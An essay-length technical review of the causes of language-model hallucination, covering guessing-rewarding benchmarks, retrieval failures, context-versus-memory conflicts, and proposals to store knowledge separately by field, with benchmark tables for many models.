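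Singletons matter here mainly because they help estimate how much a text leaves out. Alan Turing used the share of a sample that had occurred only once to estimate the chance of meeting something new. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a text concern people who appear just once, about a fifth of further statements will probably concern people who don't appear in it at all. A model trained on that text can't have learned those birthdays, however large it is or however well it keeps its facts apart.

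A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors but have a large $\delta$. Pre-training discourages a large $\delta$, since a model with one could lower its penalty just by rescaling its probabilities. The argument therefore applies to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to every question it didn't contain.

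Their analysis allows for interference as a cause of error, alongside missing facts and mistakes in the training text. They first prove that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors, so anything that makes the two harder to distinguish raises the error rate. One of their examples is an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", the model uses only the words "out of". It therefore makes the same prediction for both, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind", and it must be wrong at least half the time. A transformer would have a similar problem with two subjects whose vectors were nearly identical.

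### Tests that reward guessing

A missing fact explains why a model can't give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, answering earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so developers who optimise for these scores also train their models to guess.

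They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t=0.9$ the deduction is 9 points. The guess at 30% confidence would then lose 6 points on average, and answering would raise the expected score only when confidence is above 90%.

Some recent benchmarks do penalise guesses. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 questions from six fields, without documents or search, and told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Of the responses that weren't fully correct, the hallucination rate is the share that were false, rather than partly right or refusals. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%. Larger open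 models answered more questions correctly, as in the study of references, but their hallucination rates were not consistently lower.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. The model with the most correct answers on this version is far from the most cautious. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones, so most of the following table can be calculated from the published results.

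| Model | Correct | False | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | at most 48% | 2% to 4% | 4% |

When Fable 5.1 can't give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one, while Argon nearly always refuses or answers only in part. These refusals and partial answers may also replace some correct answers, a trade-off we would expect from Guo and Li's theorem, but Argon may simply have learned less.

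In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest hallucination rate on the previous version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. Results from that version can't be compared directly with those from the current one. Still, if crowded storage largely determined how often models state falsehoods, a model that small should have had one of the highest rates. Storage limits what a model knows, but these results suggest that training and settings largely determine how it responds when it doesn't know an answer.

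Scoring has begun to change as well. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on this test a 10% weight in the company's overall index and avoiding hallucination a 5% weight. For a cautious model that gets half the questions right, one more false answer lowers the index about as much as one more correct answer raises it. Guessing therefore raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above roughly 50%, instead of whenever it is just above zero.

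### What each cause predicts

These causes can operate together, and we can seldom tell from a single wrong answer which one produced it. But different causes should require different fixes.

| Cause | What it predicts that interference does not |
|---|---|
| The fact is missing from the training text | The error remains with unlimited storage and no competing fact |
| Other text crowded the fact out | No prompt or decoding method can recover the fact |
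| Tests rewarded guessing | Penalising wrong answers reduces falsehoods without adding knowledge |
| The training text contains the error | The falsehood appears in the text, and correcting the text removes it |

Interference, by contrast, predicts that the false answer will tend to come from a similar stored fact, and that the model would answer correctly if it had never learned that fact. Experiments have confirmed versions of this for invented places and strings of random tokens. For ordinary hallucinations, nobody has removed the suspected fact from the training text and checked whether the model's answer changes.

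The prediction about guessing has the best support in current models, because their hallucination rates vary widely and independently of how much knowledge they store. But uncertainty barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on Hu and colleagues' questions about similar scientists. Interference may therefore cause a larger share of the errors that remain once a model has learned to decline questions when it is uncertain.

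Errors in the training text are the easiest cause to trace, because the false statement exists before the model repeats it. They explain popular misconceptions well. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training after the base-model stage reduces some of these misconceptions, which suggests that a model often has the correct version too. Errors in the text explain invented details less well. Three chatbots asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation gave three different titles and years, and it is unlikely that each was trained on a different false record. All three titles were about machine learning or algorithms, which is the right field.

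Reasoning recovered unused facts in two of the models Hu and colleagues tested. Smith and colleagues' reference study provides a rough test of the same effect, since it ran three Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the quality of references from 0.05 to 0.11 in the model with 8 billion weights, but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.17 in the one with 14 billion and from 0.29 to 0.21 in the one with 32 billion. These results show little sign that the models had many stored references that reasoning could recover, which fits missing or crowded-out facts better than displaced ones. The comparison isn't clean, because the reasoning runs used different decoding settings.

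### Error rates in different fields

Error rates differ between fields, as they might if shared storage mixes fields up. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit from March 2026, compared fabricated references across four research areas. The field affected the rate of fabrication more than the way the researchers framed the request.

| Research area | Fabricated references |
|---|---|
| Language processing and AI | 26.6% |
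| Biomedicine | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) attributes this order to how much of each field's literature is in the training data. Research on AI is widely available in free preprints and blogs, while structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals. That explanation is reasonable, but it is based on expected differences in coverage rather than a count of the training text.

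Hallucination rates are much lower for software packages, which are reusable code that programmers install by name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models and found that between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. The best model of 2024 already had a rate of 3.59%. Although GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned, it had the lowest rate per response, at 2.15%, partly because it refused nearly a third of the requests.

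The best-known hallucination rates in law come from a 2024 study by Dahl and others, in which models hallucinated on 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2) of questions about federal court cases. Those rates don't describe current models, but prominent law firms were still filing documents with hallucinated material in April 2026. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which cites the study, predicts more errors when people without lawyers describe their cases in everyday terms, because a model may accept a mistaken legal premise and build on it. That would be a failure to correct the user, which could happen even if the model knew only law.

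These percentages can't be used to compare law with software or biomedicine, because each study counts a different kind of error. *AA-Omniscience* uses the same measure in six fields, but Artificial Analysis publishes the results by field as colours scaled separately within each one, so readers can compare models within a field but can't tell whether models hallucinate more about law than about health. In late 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. These different strengths suggest that developers' choices of data and training matter too, because if the only difference were that some fields are more prone to contamination, every model should struggle with the same ones.

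Rarity is the better-supported explanation for the differences between research areas, but the rates alone can't rule out interference between fields. Rare facts have a weaker signal, so interference would also do the most damage in fields with little training data and could produce the same ranking. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) similarly points out that existing benchmarks for medicine, finance and code document different kinds of mistake, such as false drug interactions or plausible but wrong financial figures, but don't establish whether different processes inside the model produce them.

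Comparing equally rare topics from different fields would be more revealing. Among the 24 topics in the reference study, loan repayment in microfinance has 1,341 works, insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria have 1,331, and climate-smart agriculture for smallholders has 1,406. For a model with 70 billion weights, the formula gives about 0.27 on all three. A consistent gap between them would mean that something besides rarity and model size affects the results, though it could be the quality of the sources rather than contamination. Smith and colleagues don't report whether the field explains any of the remaining variance, but they have released the references from the open models. Researchers could use these to check whether the false references on malaria name journals and authors from economics more often than expected by chance.

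## How far does retrieval solve the problem?

A model that can't reliably recall an obscure reference could look it up instead. Retrieval supplies relevant documents when a question is asked, and the model answers from their text. The fact then doesn't have to be stored in the weights, so the storage limit that Guo and Li analysed doesn't apply to it.

### From question to answer

The model first writes a query from the user's question. A search engine compares the query with its documents, either by the words they share or by the similarity of vectors that a separate neural network computes. The system selects a few results and puts their text into the prompt. Attention then carries details from this text to the position where the answer begins, and the model writes the answer.

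When a model uses retrieval, its weights still affect almost every step. A model that confuses two people with similar names may search for the wrong one. It also uses its training to judge which results are relevant and to interpret them, and it may guess when the documents leave a gap. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a system that was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The documents covered 2018 but contained nothing about fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised no money.

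A search engine that compares vectors has weights of its own, and it too does worst on rare subjects. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites tests in which such engines did far worse than ordinary keyword search on simple questions about people, places and other entities. In those tests, they worked mainly for entities that were common in their training data. Yet retrieval is most needed for rare subjects, because Smith and colleagues found that recall from the weights is worst for them.

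### The same models with and without search

On short questions with one clear answer, search removes most errors. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that models with search correctly answered 89% to 93% of a sample from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of the set, recommends using its questions only to test knowledge stored in a model's weights, because models with tools get nearly all of them right.

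*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compared four commercial models with and without their built-in web search. Its current version reports tests from August 2026. In one set, 783 questions covered dated facts from before May 2024, which the models could have learned in training. Another 288 questions covered facts that had changed since training, such as who now holds an office. The models could choose whether to search, up to twice per question. For the changed facts, Kale also tested a simple alternative that always ran a Google search and gave the model a summary of the top two results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

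| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, built-in search | Recent facts, built-in search | Recent facts, Google summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 60.8 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 66.2 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 71.4 | 90.9 |

With search, the two smaller models gained more than 30 points on older facts and the two larger ones gained about 15, but search removed between half and just over two-thirds of the errors in all four. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) also found that search helped weaker models more when they had to detect and correct hallucinations, though weaker models with search could still do worse than the best models without it.

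Search can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of the questions about older facts. With search, it correctly answered 295 questions that it had got wrong without search, but it got 33 wrong that it had answered correctly. It got another 143 wrong both times.

On recent facts, the models didn't search for 6% to 12% of the questions, and they got every one of those wrong. When they searched and still failed, it was usually because they hadn't found the right text. Two annotators classified a sample of these failures. For Haiku, 39% came from a poor query, 48% from poor or outdated sources, and 13% from misusing a source that contained the answer. Misuse was the least common cause in all four models. The Google summaries raised accuracy by about 20 points or more, which also suggests that the search was at fault, though the two set-ups differ in too many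 ways for a controlled comparison.

Facts that change quickly are hard for small models too. *Search From the Start* (2026) tested a 400-million-weight model whose pre-training included searching. Search raised its accuracy from 6.0% to 21.8%. With search, it correctly answered 34.6% of questions about facts that never change, but only 9.1% of questions about fast-changing facts.

### Longer answers in law and medicine

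In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which models held three-turn conversations and had to cite a source for each factual claim. Another model searched for the sources and read them. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist as described or didn't support it, so a true claim with the wrong source also counted. For programming, where citations are rare, Fan and colleagues instead counted responses that used packages or functions that don't exist. The table gives the hallucination rates in per cent.

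| Subject | GPT-5.2 (thinking), no search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Legal questions | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |

Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines, where the answer depends on what a particular document says. It didn't help GPT-5.2 with law or Claude with programming. Many of the legal questions resemble bar exam questions, such as whether a court would admit a witness's testimony. Much of the difficulty is in applying a rule, so finding more documents may add little.

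Search reduced bad references much more than it reduced unsupported claims. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a false or garbled reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% with search, but the share that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For example, one model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when they must have answers that don't change over time.

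The model may have filled in such details from its weights. A simpler explanation is that it never retrieved them, because many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. The checker also makes mistakes. In about 88% of cases, it agreed with two human reviewers on whether a source supported a claim, so a rate near 30% may partly reflect its errors.

Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from Magesh and others' 2025 audit of leading AI tools for legal research. They tested general models with ordinary web search rather than tools built for lawyers, so their results don't show whether those tools have improved since the audit. The results do show that, by early 2026, web access had not made two leading general models reliable on such questions, since about a third of the models' legal claims still failed the check.

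### When the document contradicts the weights

Even after a successful search, the model has to rely on the document rather than on what it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example from football. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final will have learned that Argentina are the champions, so a passage reporting that Spain beat them should override its memory. If the passage is false, the model should rely on its memory instead.

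When given only one document, recent models usually accept its claims, true or not. In the single-author preprint *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence before each of 450 questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered from memory and then saw the same sentence as a new source, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

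In that second condition, models were less likely to accept the false sentence when it was about a well-known subject. Llama 4 Maverick accepted it for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects and 53.8% of the most popular ones. Retrieval therefore has the most influence on rare facts, which helps when the document is right, but the model has little information in its weights to correct a wrong one.

Instructions also greatly affect how often models follow the document. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, they nearly always followed it, but when he told them to use their own knowledge, they followed the document between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

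Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital. Across six kinds of fact, larger models more often gave the answer they had learned instead of the one in the prompt. This is partly because small models hadn't learned the facts, but nearly all models above about a billion weights knew the capitals, so in those cases the prompt did compete with the model's memory. A fluent passage supporting the false statement made every model more likely to accept it. Changing only the form of the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more.

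One of their tests bears on contamination between fields. They inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. With 128 tokens of this text, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights gave the false capital 93% of the time, compared with 29% without it. In some Qwen and Ministral models, the same paragraph instead made the learned answer more common. The biology text therefore changed the answers to geography questions, but only by changing whether the model relied on the false statement or on its training, and both candidate answers were still capitals.

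### How weights override a passage

The passage and the weights both add to the score of each possible answer, just as separate contributions add up in ordinary recall. In a made-up example, attention copies "Spain" from the passage and adds 5 to that answer's score, while the layers that store facts add 6 to the score for "Argentina". The model then answers "Argentina" even though the passage is correct.

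According to Jeripity Venkata, a 2025 study by Sun and others found two causes of such failures. Some attention heads attend to the right words in the passage but don't carry them into the answer, and some feed-forward layers add the learned answer so strongly that it replaces the one in the passage. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found a similar division in models that process images, where attention pushes the answer towards what the image shows and feed-forward layers push it towards what the model had learned. Fouilhé and colleagues could read the outcome from the model's vectors only in the second half of the network.

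Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that many influential heads draw on both the model's memory and the passage. Engineers therefore can't simply switch off the heads that use the unwanted source. The researchers switched off single heads in Gemma-2b while it answered questions about capitals. Switching off one head raised the probability of the passage's answer by 13 points when the passage was a bare false sentence, but lowered it by 17 points when the false claim came in a coherent paragraph. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

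Combining interventions doesn't reliably help either. With the coherent paragraph, the model gave the learned answer a probability of 3%. Intervening on the three best components raised this to 24%, but intervening on the ten best raised it only to 14%. Li and colleagues got better results by running the model twice. In the first run, they saved the outputs of a few heads that had a consistent effect across all kinds of conflict. In the second, they added scaled copies of those outputs. The method can make the model favour either source, but someone still has to decide which to trust.

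### Facts replaced in compression

Some systems shorten long documents before the model reads them, and knowledge stored in the weights can also interfere at this step. *When Less is More* (2026) studied a system in which one model, the compressor, turns a passage into a small number of vectors, and a second model reconstructs the text from them. The study used passages with altered facts, such as Einstein being born in France, and then asked multiple-choice questions about those facts. The wrong options included answers that are true in the real world.

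Larger compressors preserved the altered facts less well. The second model was always the same Llama model with 8 billion weights. When the vectors took up a sixteenth of the passage's length, accuracy was 83% with a Qwen compressor of 4 billion weights and 67% with one of 32 billion. With Llama compressors, it fell from 82% at 3 billion weights to 65% at 90 billion. The paper calls this "knowledge overwriting". In one case, a passage about the blue-banded bee came back as one about the honey bee.

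The usual measures of quality did not detect the problem, because the reconstructed text shared about as many words with the original as before, or more. At 64-fold compression, the smallest compressors also did badly, and those with 3 to 4 billion weights did best.

This is clear evidence that learned knowledge can displace a fact in a supplied text. It applies less directly to ordinary retrieval, in which the model can attend to every word of the passage. The false fact may also have come from the second model rather than the compressor. A larger compressor may produce vaguer vectors, so that the second model supplies the missing details from what it learned in training, and the paper's measurements of the vectors fit this explanation.

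### A search that returns the wrong field

Retrieval can also mix up fields even when no stored facts conflict. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gives the example of the question "When is ACL 2024?" ACL can mean the Association for Computational Linguistics, which holds a conference on language technology, or the Austin City Limits music festival.

Suppose a linguist asks this question. The model writes the query "ACL 2024 dates", which leaves out the field. The search engine returns pages about both events, because both contain the name, the year and a set of dates. The system selects one page about each event. The conference page gives 11–16 August, and the festival page gives 4–6 and 11–13 October. The model treats both pages as describing one event and answers that ACL 2024 takes place in August and October.

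Comparing the full name of the subject behind each part of the answer would catch this error, which a citation check would miss because each date has a page that supports it. The August dates belong to the "Association for Computational Linguistics" and the October dates to the "Austin City Limits Music Festival". Since the names differ, the system should either give both events with their own dates or ask which one the user means.

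Lee and colleagues use a similar test to classify answers automatically. They built about 36,000 questions from Wikipedia's lists of subjects that share a name, each paired with documents about at least two of those subjects. An answer is complete if it gives every subject's full name and the right fact for each, and merged if it combines several facts without saying which subject each is about. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave complete answers to 58% of the questions and Mistral-7B to 43%. Both models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

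A filter against false documents could make this problem worse. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) studies ambiguous names, misinformation and irrelevant text together, and warns that a remedy for one can make another worse. If four pages describe the festival and one describes the conference, a system that keeps only what most pages agree on would discard the page the linguist needs.

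Comparing names also fails if every selected page is about the festival, because all the names agree. The linguist then gets correctly cited October dates for the wrong event. To prevent this, the system has to check whether the pages belong to the field the user is asking about before it compares names. If the conversation has mentioned linguistics, the model can add that word to its query. Otherwise, the system has to ask which event the user means, because the question doesn't make that clear.

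## Would storing each field separately help?

Retrieval adds a store outside the model but leaves the fields mixed together in its weights. Li proposes a more radical remedy, which is to build the model with a separate store for each field. Other researchers have built and tested models that divide their storage, though seldom by field.

### Choosing the field first

Li's proposed system would learn from a library of short statements instead of running text. Each statement has four parts: a concept, a relation, a field and a second concept. "An apple is a fruit" belongs to biology and "Apple is a company" belongs to business, so the two entries don't conflict. The fields form a hierarchy, and some relations pass from a field to its subfields. If an atom is a particle in physics, it is also a particle in quantum physics. Contrasts don't pass down, so the contrast between waves and particles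 in physics doesn't carry over to quantum physics.

The system would answer a question in three steps. It first scores every field against the question and keeps those above a threshold. For "What is an atom?", Li's illustration gives 40% to quantum physics, 30% to classical physics, 20% to Dalton's chemistry and 10% to a branch of computer science. For each field it keeps, the system then chooses relations, such as "is a" or "part of". Finally, it chooses a concept from that field's own vocabulary. If $F(d)$ is the vocabulary of field $d$ and $z_c$ is the score of concept $c$, the probability of choosing $c$ is

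$$p(c)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'\in F(d)}e^{z_{c'}}}\ \text{ if } c\in F(d),\qquad p(c)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

In Li's example, the quantum branch outputs "field excitation" and the Dalton branch "indivisible unit". The system gives both answers and labels each with its field. This would help with ambiguous questions, because the user could see which theory each answer came from.

### What the proof covers

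Li's main theorem is that leakage between fields is exactly zero when the system chooses only from existing concepts. The proof takes one step. A concept outside $F(d)$ has probability zero, so the system can't produce it. Suppose "indivisible unit" scores 5 and "field excitation" scores 3. A model that can produce both would usually give Dalton's answer, but the quantum branch can't, because "indivisible unit" isn't in its vocabulary.

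This guarantee comes from the restricted vocabulary, not from how the weights store knowledge. An ordinary language model would satisfy the same theorem if engineers gave it the same list of permitted answers. Li's design also still shares weights between fields. One matrix computes the concept scores for every field, and all fields use the same base vector for each relation. Training on chemistry could therefore change which concept ranks first in physics, and thus the answer to a physics question, even though every term in that answer would still belong to physics.

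Li acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't cover the first two steps. If the system chooses Dalton's chemistry for a question about quantum physics, the whole answer comes from the wrong field, but leakage is still zero. It could also choose "part of" when the correct relation is "causes". Even with the right field and relation, it could state that the influenza virus causes tuberculosis, since both terms belong to the study of infectious lung disease.

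The library can contain errors. Before adding a statement, the system checks that it doesn't create a circular definition, reverse an established cause and effect, or contradict another statement in the same field. A false statement can pass all three checks. Li also expects that an ordinary language model may have to extract the first library from text, and its mistakes could then become training data.

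Two parts of the design still allow unrestricted text. When no existing concept scores well enough, the system composes a new term piece by piece and marks it as provisional. To produce readable prose, it passes its statements to a separate small language model, which could add a false detail.

Li compares his fields to modules in a programming language, where a compiler rejects a program that uses another module's private functions. The comparison also shows the limit of such checks, because a compiler that requires a function to return a whole number will still accept the wrong whole number.

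The promised experiments would use about 5,000 statements on respiratory diseases and compare Li's system with GPT-4 and Claude, among others. Li had apparently not published any results by October 2026. One planned test measures leakage, but Li expects none because of how the system is built, so any leakage would point to a programming error. The six fields in the experiments all lie within respiratory medicine, so success would be weak evidence about fields as far apart as law and chemistry.

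### Do experts divide by field?

Mixture-of-experts models already divide much of their weights among separate experts, although nobody assigns the experts to fields. Experts could still specialize in fields such as chemistry or law during training, but researchers disagree about how much they do.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, grouped the MMLU exam questions into nine areas, including mathematics, chemistry, and business and law. They listed the experts that received the most weight in each area, then compared each pair of lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on either. This ratio averaged about 0.87 in each of three models. Two lists of eight experts that share seven score $7/9$, or 0.78, so in the models that use eight experts at a time, a typical pair of areas shared seven or all eight. The widely shared experts seemed to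 handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts handled knowledge specific to a field.

These figures probably exaggerate the sharing. Wang and colleagues generally recorded the gate's choice only at the last token of each question. Every question was multiple-choice, so the last tokens may have been very similar across subjects.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied single neurons inside the experts. They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the output, including the weight that the gate gave its expert, and selected the top 6.25% in each layer. In six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Chance alone would give about 6%.

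The kinds of text were chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and computer code, which differ in language and form as well as subject. Form clearly mattered, because the overlap averaged only 35% when Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with running text of the same kind. Law and chemistry written in the same format might therefore share many more neurons than medicine and code do.

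The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For each kind of text, Zhou and colleagues found that 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons important only to that kind. The gate used those experts more for the matching text, but it also used them for other kinds. Specialised knowledge is therefore concentrated in some experts but not stored separately. This is consistent with a pruning test in which removing a quarter of the neurons from GLM-4.7-Flash, chosen individually across experts, left its average score 2.9 percentage points higher than a method that removes whole experts.

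None of this shows that dividing the weights among experts makes a model more truthful. Smith and colleagues studied scholarly references and found that recall was better on well-covered topics whatever the model's architecture, so mixture-of-experts models had the same weakness on rare topics as dense ones.

### A million small slots

A memory layer, the kind that Lin and colleagues updated sparsely to protect old facts, divides storage much more finely. It takes the place of a feed-forward layer, and each of its slots has a key and a value. The model compares its current vector with the keys, finds the few best matches and mixes their values:

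$$y=\sum_{i\in I}s_i v_i$$

Here $I$ is the set of best-matching slots, $v_i$ is the value in slot $i$, and the shares $s_i$ add up to one. Comparing the vector with a million keys would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) solved this by building each key from two halves. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys give about a million combinations, and the model searches only the lists. Each training example updates only a few slots, which should leave most other facts unchanged.

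In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) added such layers to a model with 1.3 billion weights and trained it on a trillion tokens. The table compares this model with others on two sets of factual questions.

| Model | Total weights | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| Memory, 1 million slots | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
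| Memory, 64 million slots | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 (dense) | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, because the two models have about the same number of weights and need about the same computation per token. The memory model did much better, so the way a model arranges its storage affects how many facts it can recall. But extra storage isn't enough by itself. The largest memory model has about 20 times as many weights as Llama 2 and scored slightly lower, though Llama 2 was trained with ten times as much computation.

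The advantage was smaller in a larger model. With a base of 8 billion weights and the same amount of training text, memory layers raised the NaturalQuestions score from 25.2 to 27.1 and the TriviaQA score from 63.6 to 68.2.

Nothing in these layers separates fields. The improved version's three memory layers share one pool of slots. The model finds slots by similarity, so it may well use some of the same slots for two people with similar names, even if their professions differ. Berges and colleagues only hope that memory layers will lead to fewer hallucinations. Their factual tests measured how closely the models' answers matched the correct ones and didn't examine what the wrong answers contained.

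### A table indexed by phrases

DeepSeek has developed a lookup table called Engram that finds entries by their wording. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary transformers waste several layers on recognising fixed phrases. In one example, a model needed six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person. Engram uses a fixed formula to convert the last two or three tokens into row numbers, then fetches the vectors stored in those rows.

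Possible phrases far outnumber rows, so different phrases often share a row. To reduce the confusion, Engram looks up each phrase in eight tables, each using a different formula to pick the row. Two phrases that share a row in one table will rarely share rows in the others, so their combined vectors can still be used to distinguish them.

A phrase with two meanings is harder to handle, because Engram looks up the same rows for "critical mass" in a text on nuclear reactors as in one on social movements. A gate compares those rows with the model's current vector, which already reflects the earlier words, and reduces their contribution if the two don't match. Engram thus relies on context to keep the meanings apart, as attention does in an ordinary model.

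Cheng and colleagues trained two models of 26.7 billion weights on the same text. One was a pure mixture of experts. In the other, they replaced 17 of the 72 experts that the gate chooses from with an Engram table of 5.7 billion weights. A third model had a larger table.

| Test | No table | 5.7 billion weights in table | 18.5 billion weights in table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
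| PopQA (facts about well-known and obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

The first table improved reasoning more than factual recall, and it barely changed the score on PopQA. If its main effect had been to stop facts from interfering with each other, I would have expected the largest gains on recall tests. Cheng and colleagues suggest instead that the table frees the early layers from recognising phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning.

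They also switched the table off in a finished model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their earlier level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to between 81% and 93%. So the model had come to rely on the table for facts. However, the researchers point out that a model that has always had a table is badly prepared to work without one, so we can't conclude that the table held 60% to 70% of the facts.

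Engram is already in use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released model with 552 billion weights in its main network and 196 billion, about a quarter of the total, in Engram tables. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) examines this kind of memory in that model and in one from Qwen.

### Facts kept outside, and modules trained apart

Some models are designed from the start to use an external store. Cheng and colleagues mention several, including REALM and RETRO, and note that engineers can edit or enlarge such a store without retraining the model. A developer can also exclude looked-up facts from the training penalty, so that training doesn't reward the model for memorising them. That would free weights for other uses and remove one source of interference. As with ordinary retrieval, the model would still have to form the right query.

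FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, comes closer to having a module for each field. It starts from a common model trained on public text. Different organisations then train extra modules on their own data, without sharing it, and the modules are combined into one mixture of experts. An organisation can later withdraw its module. FlexOlmo is designed to give organisations control over their data, so each module covers one owner's data, which only sometimes matches a field. The modules also still share a good deal, because they all work with the same common model.

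Gradient routing, a training method that Cloud and others proposed in 2024, confines chosen knowledge to chosen weights. When the model trains on chemistry, for example, the method can block changes to all weights outside a reserved region, so the training can't overwrite a legal fact stored elsewhere. But unless someone switches that region off, it still contributes to the model's answers about law, and training on chemistry can still change those answers. Complete protection requires keeping the fields separate both when the model trains and when it answers.

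### Dividing a fixed budget

Storing each field separately doesn't add storage. Guo and Li's theorem implies that a single pool that has 10 bits per fact and recognises every fact accepts at least $2^{-10}$, about 0.00098, of the plausible falsehoods.

Now suppose a designer divides the pool between two fields of equal size and gives law 12 bits per fact and chemistry 8. Law then accepts 0.00024 of its falsehoods and chemistry accepts 0.0039. If each field has equally many plausible falsehoods, the average is

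$$\tfrac12\left(2^{-12}+2^{-8}\right)\approx0.0021$$

That is more than twice the pooled rate. Losing two bits quadruples chemistry's errors, while gaining two bits removes only three-quarters of law's errors, which were already rare. Even with an equal split, separate storage can only match the ideal pool. The designer must also decide in advance how much space each field needs, whereas with a shared pool, training can adjust the split to suit the text.

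The theorem describes the best possible memory. A real network that stores all fields together might waste space because its facts interfere, and storing the fields separately could recover some of that space. Guo and Li's small networks used about 12% more memory than the minimum for the errors they made. With the same overhead at 10 bits per fact, a network would perform like an ideal memory with 8.9 bits, and removing all the waste would roughly halve the falsehoods it accepted. This is my extrapolation from networks with far less memory per fact, and nothing suggests that all the waste came from mixing fields.

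Li's restricted vocabulary has a different advantage, which is that it leaves fewer entities to choose from. Picking one of the 1,247 entities in his respiratory database takes 10.3 bits of information. If the six fields are equally large, picking one of the 208 or so in a known field takes 7.7. This reduction comes from knowing the field, which an ordinary model can often infer from the question.

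### What fields gain from sharing

Fields have much in common. Legal and chemical texts use the same grammar, and both require arithmetic and inference from evidence. A model that stored each field completely separately would have to store all of this again for each one.

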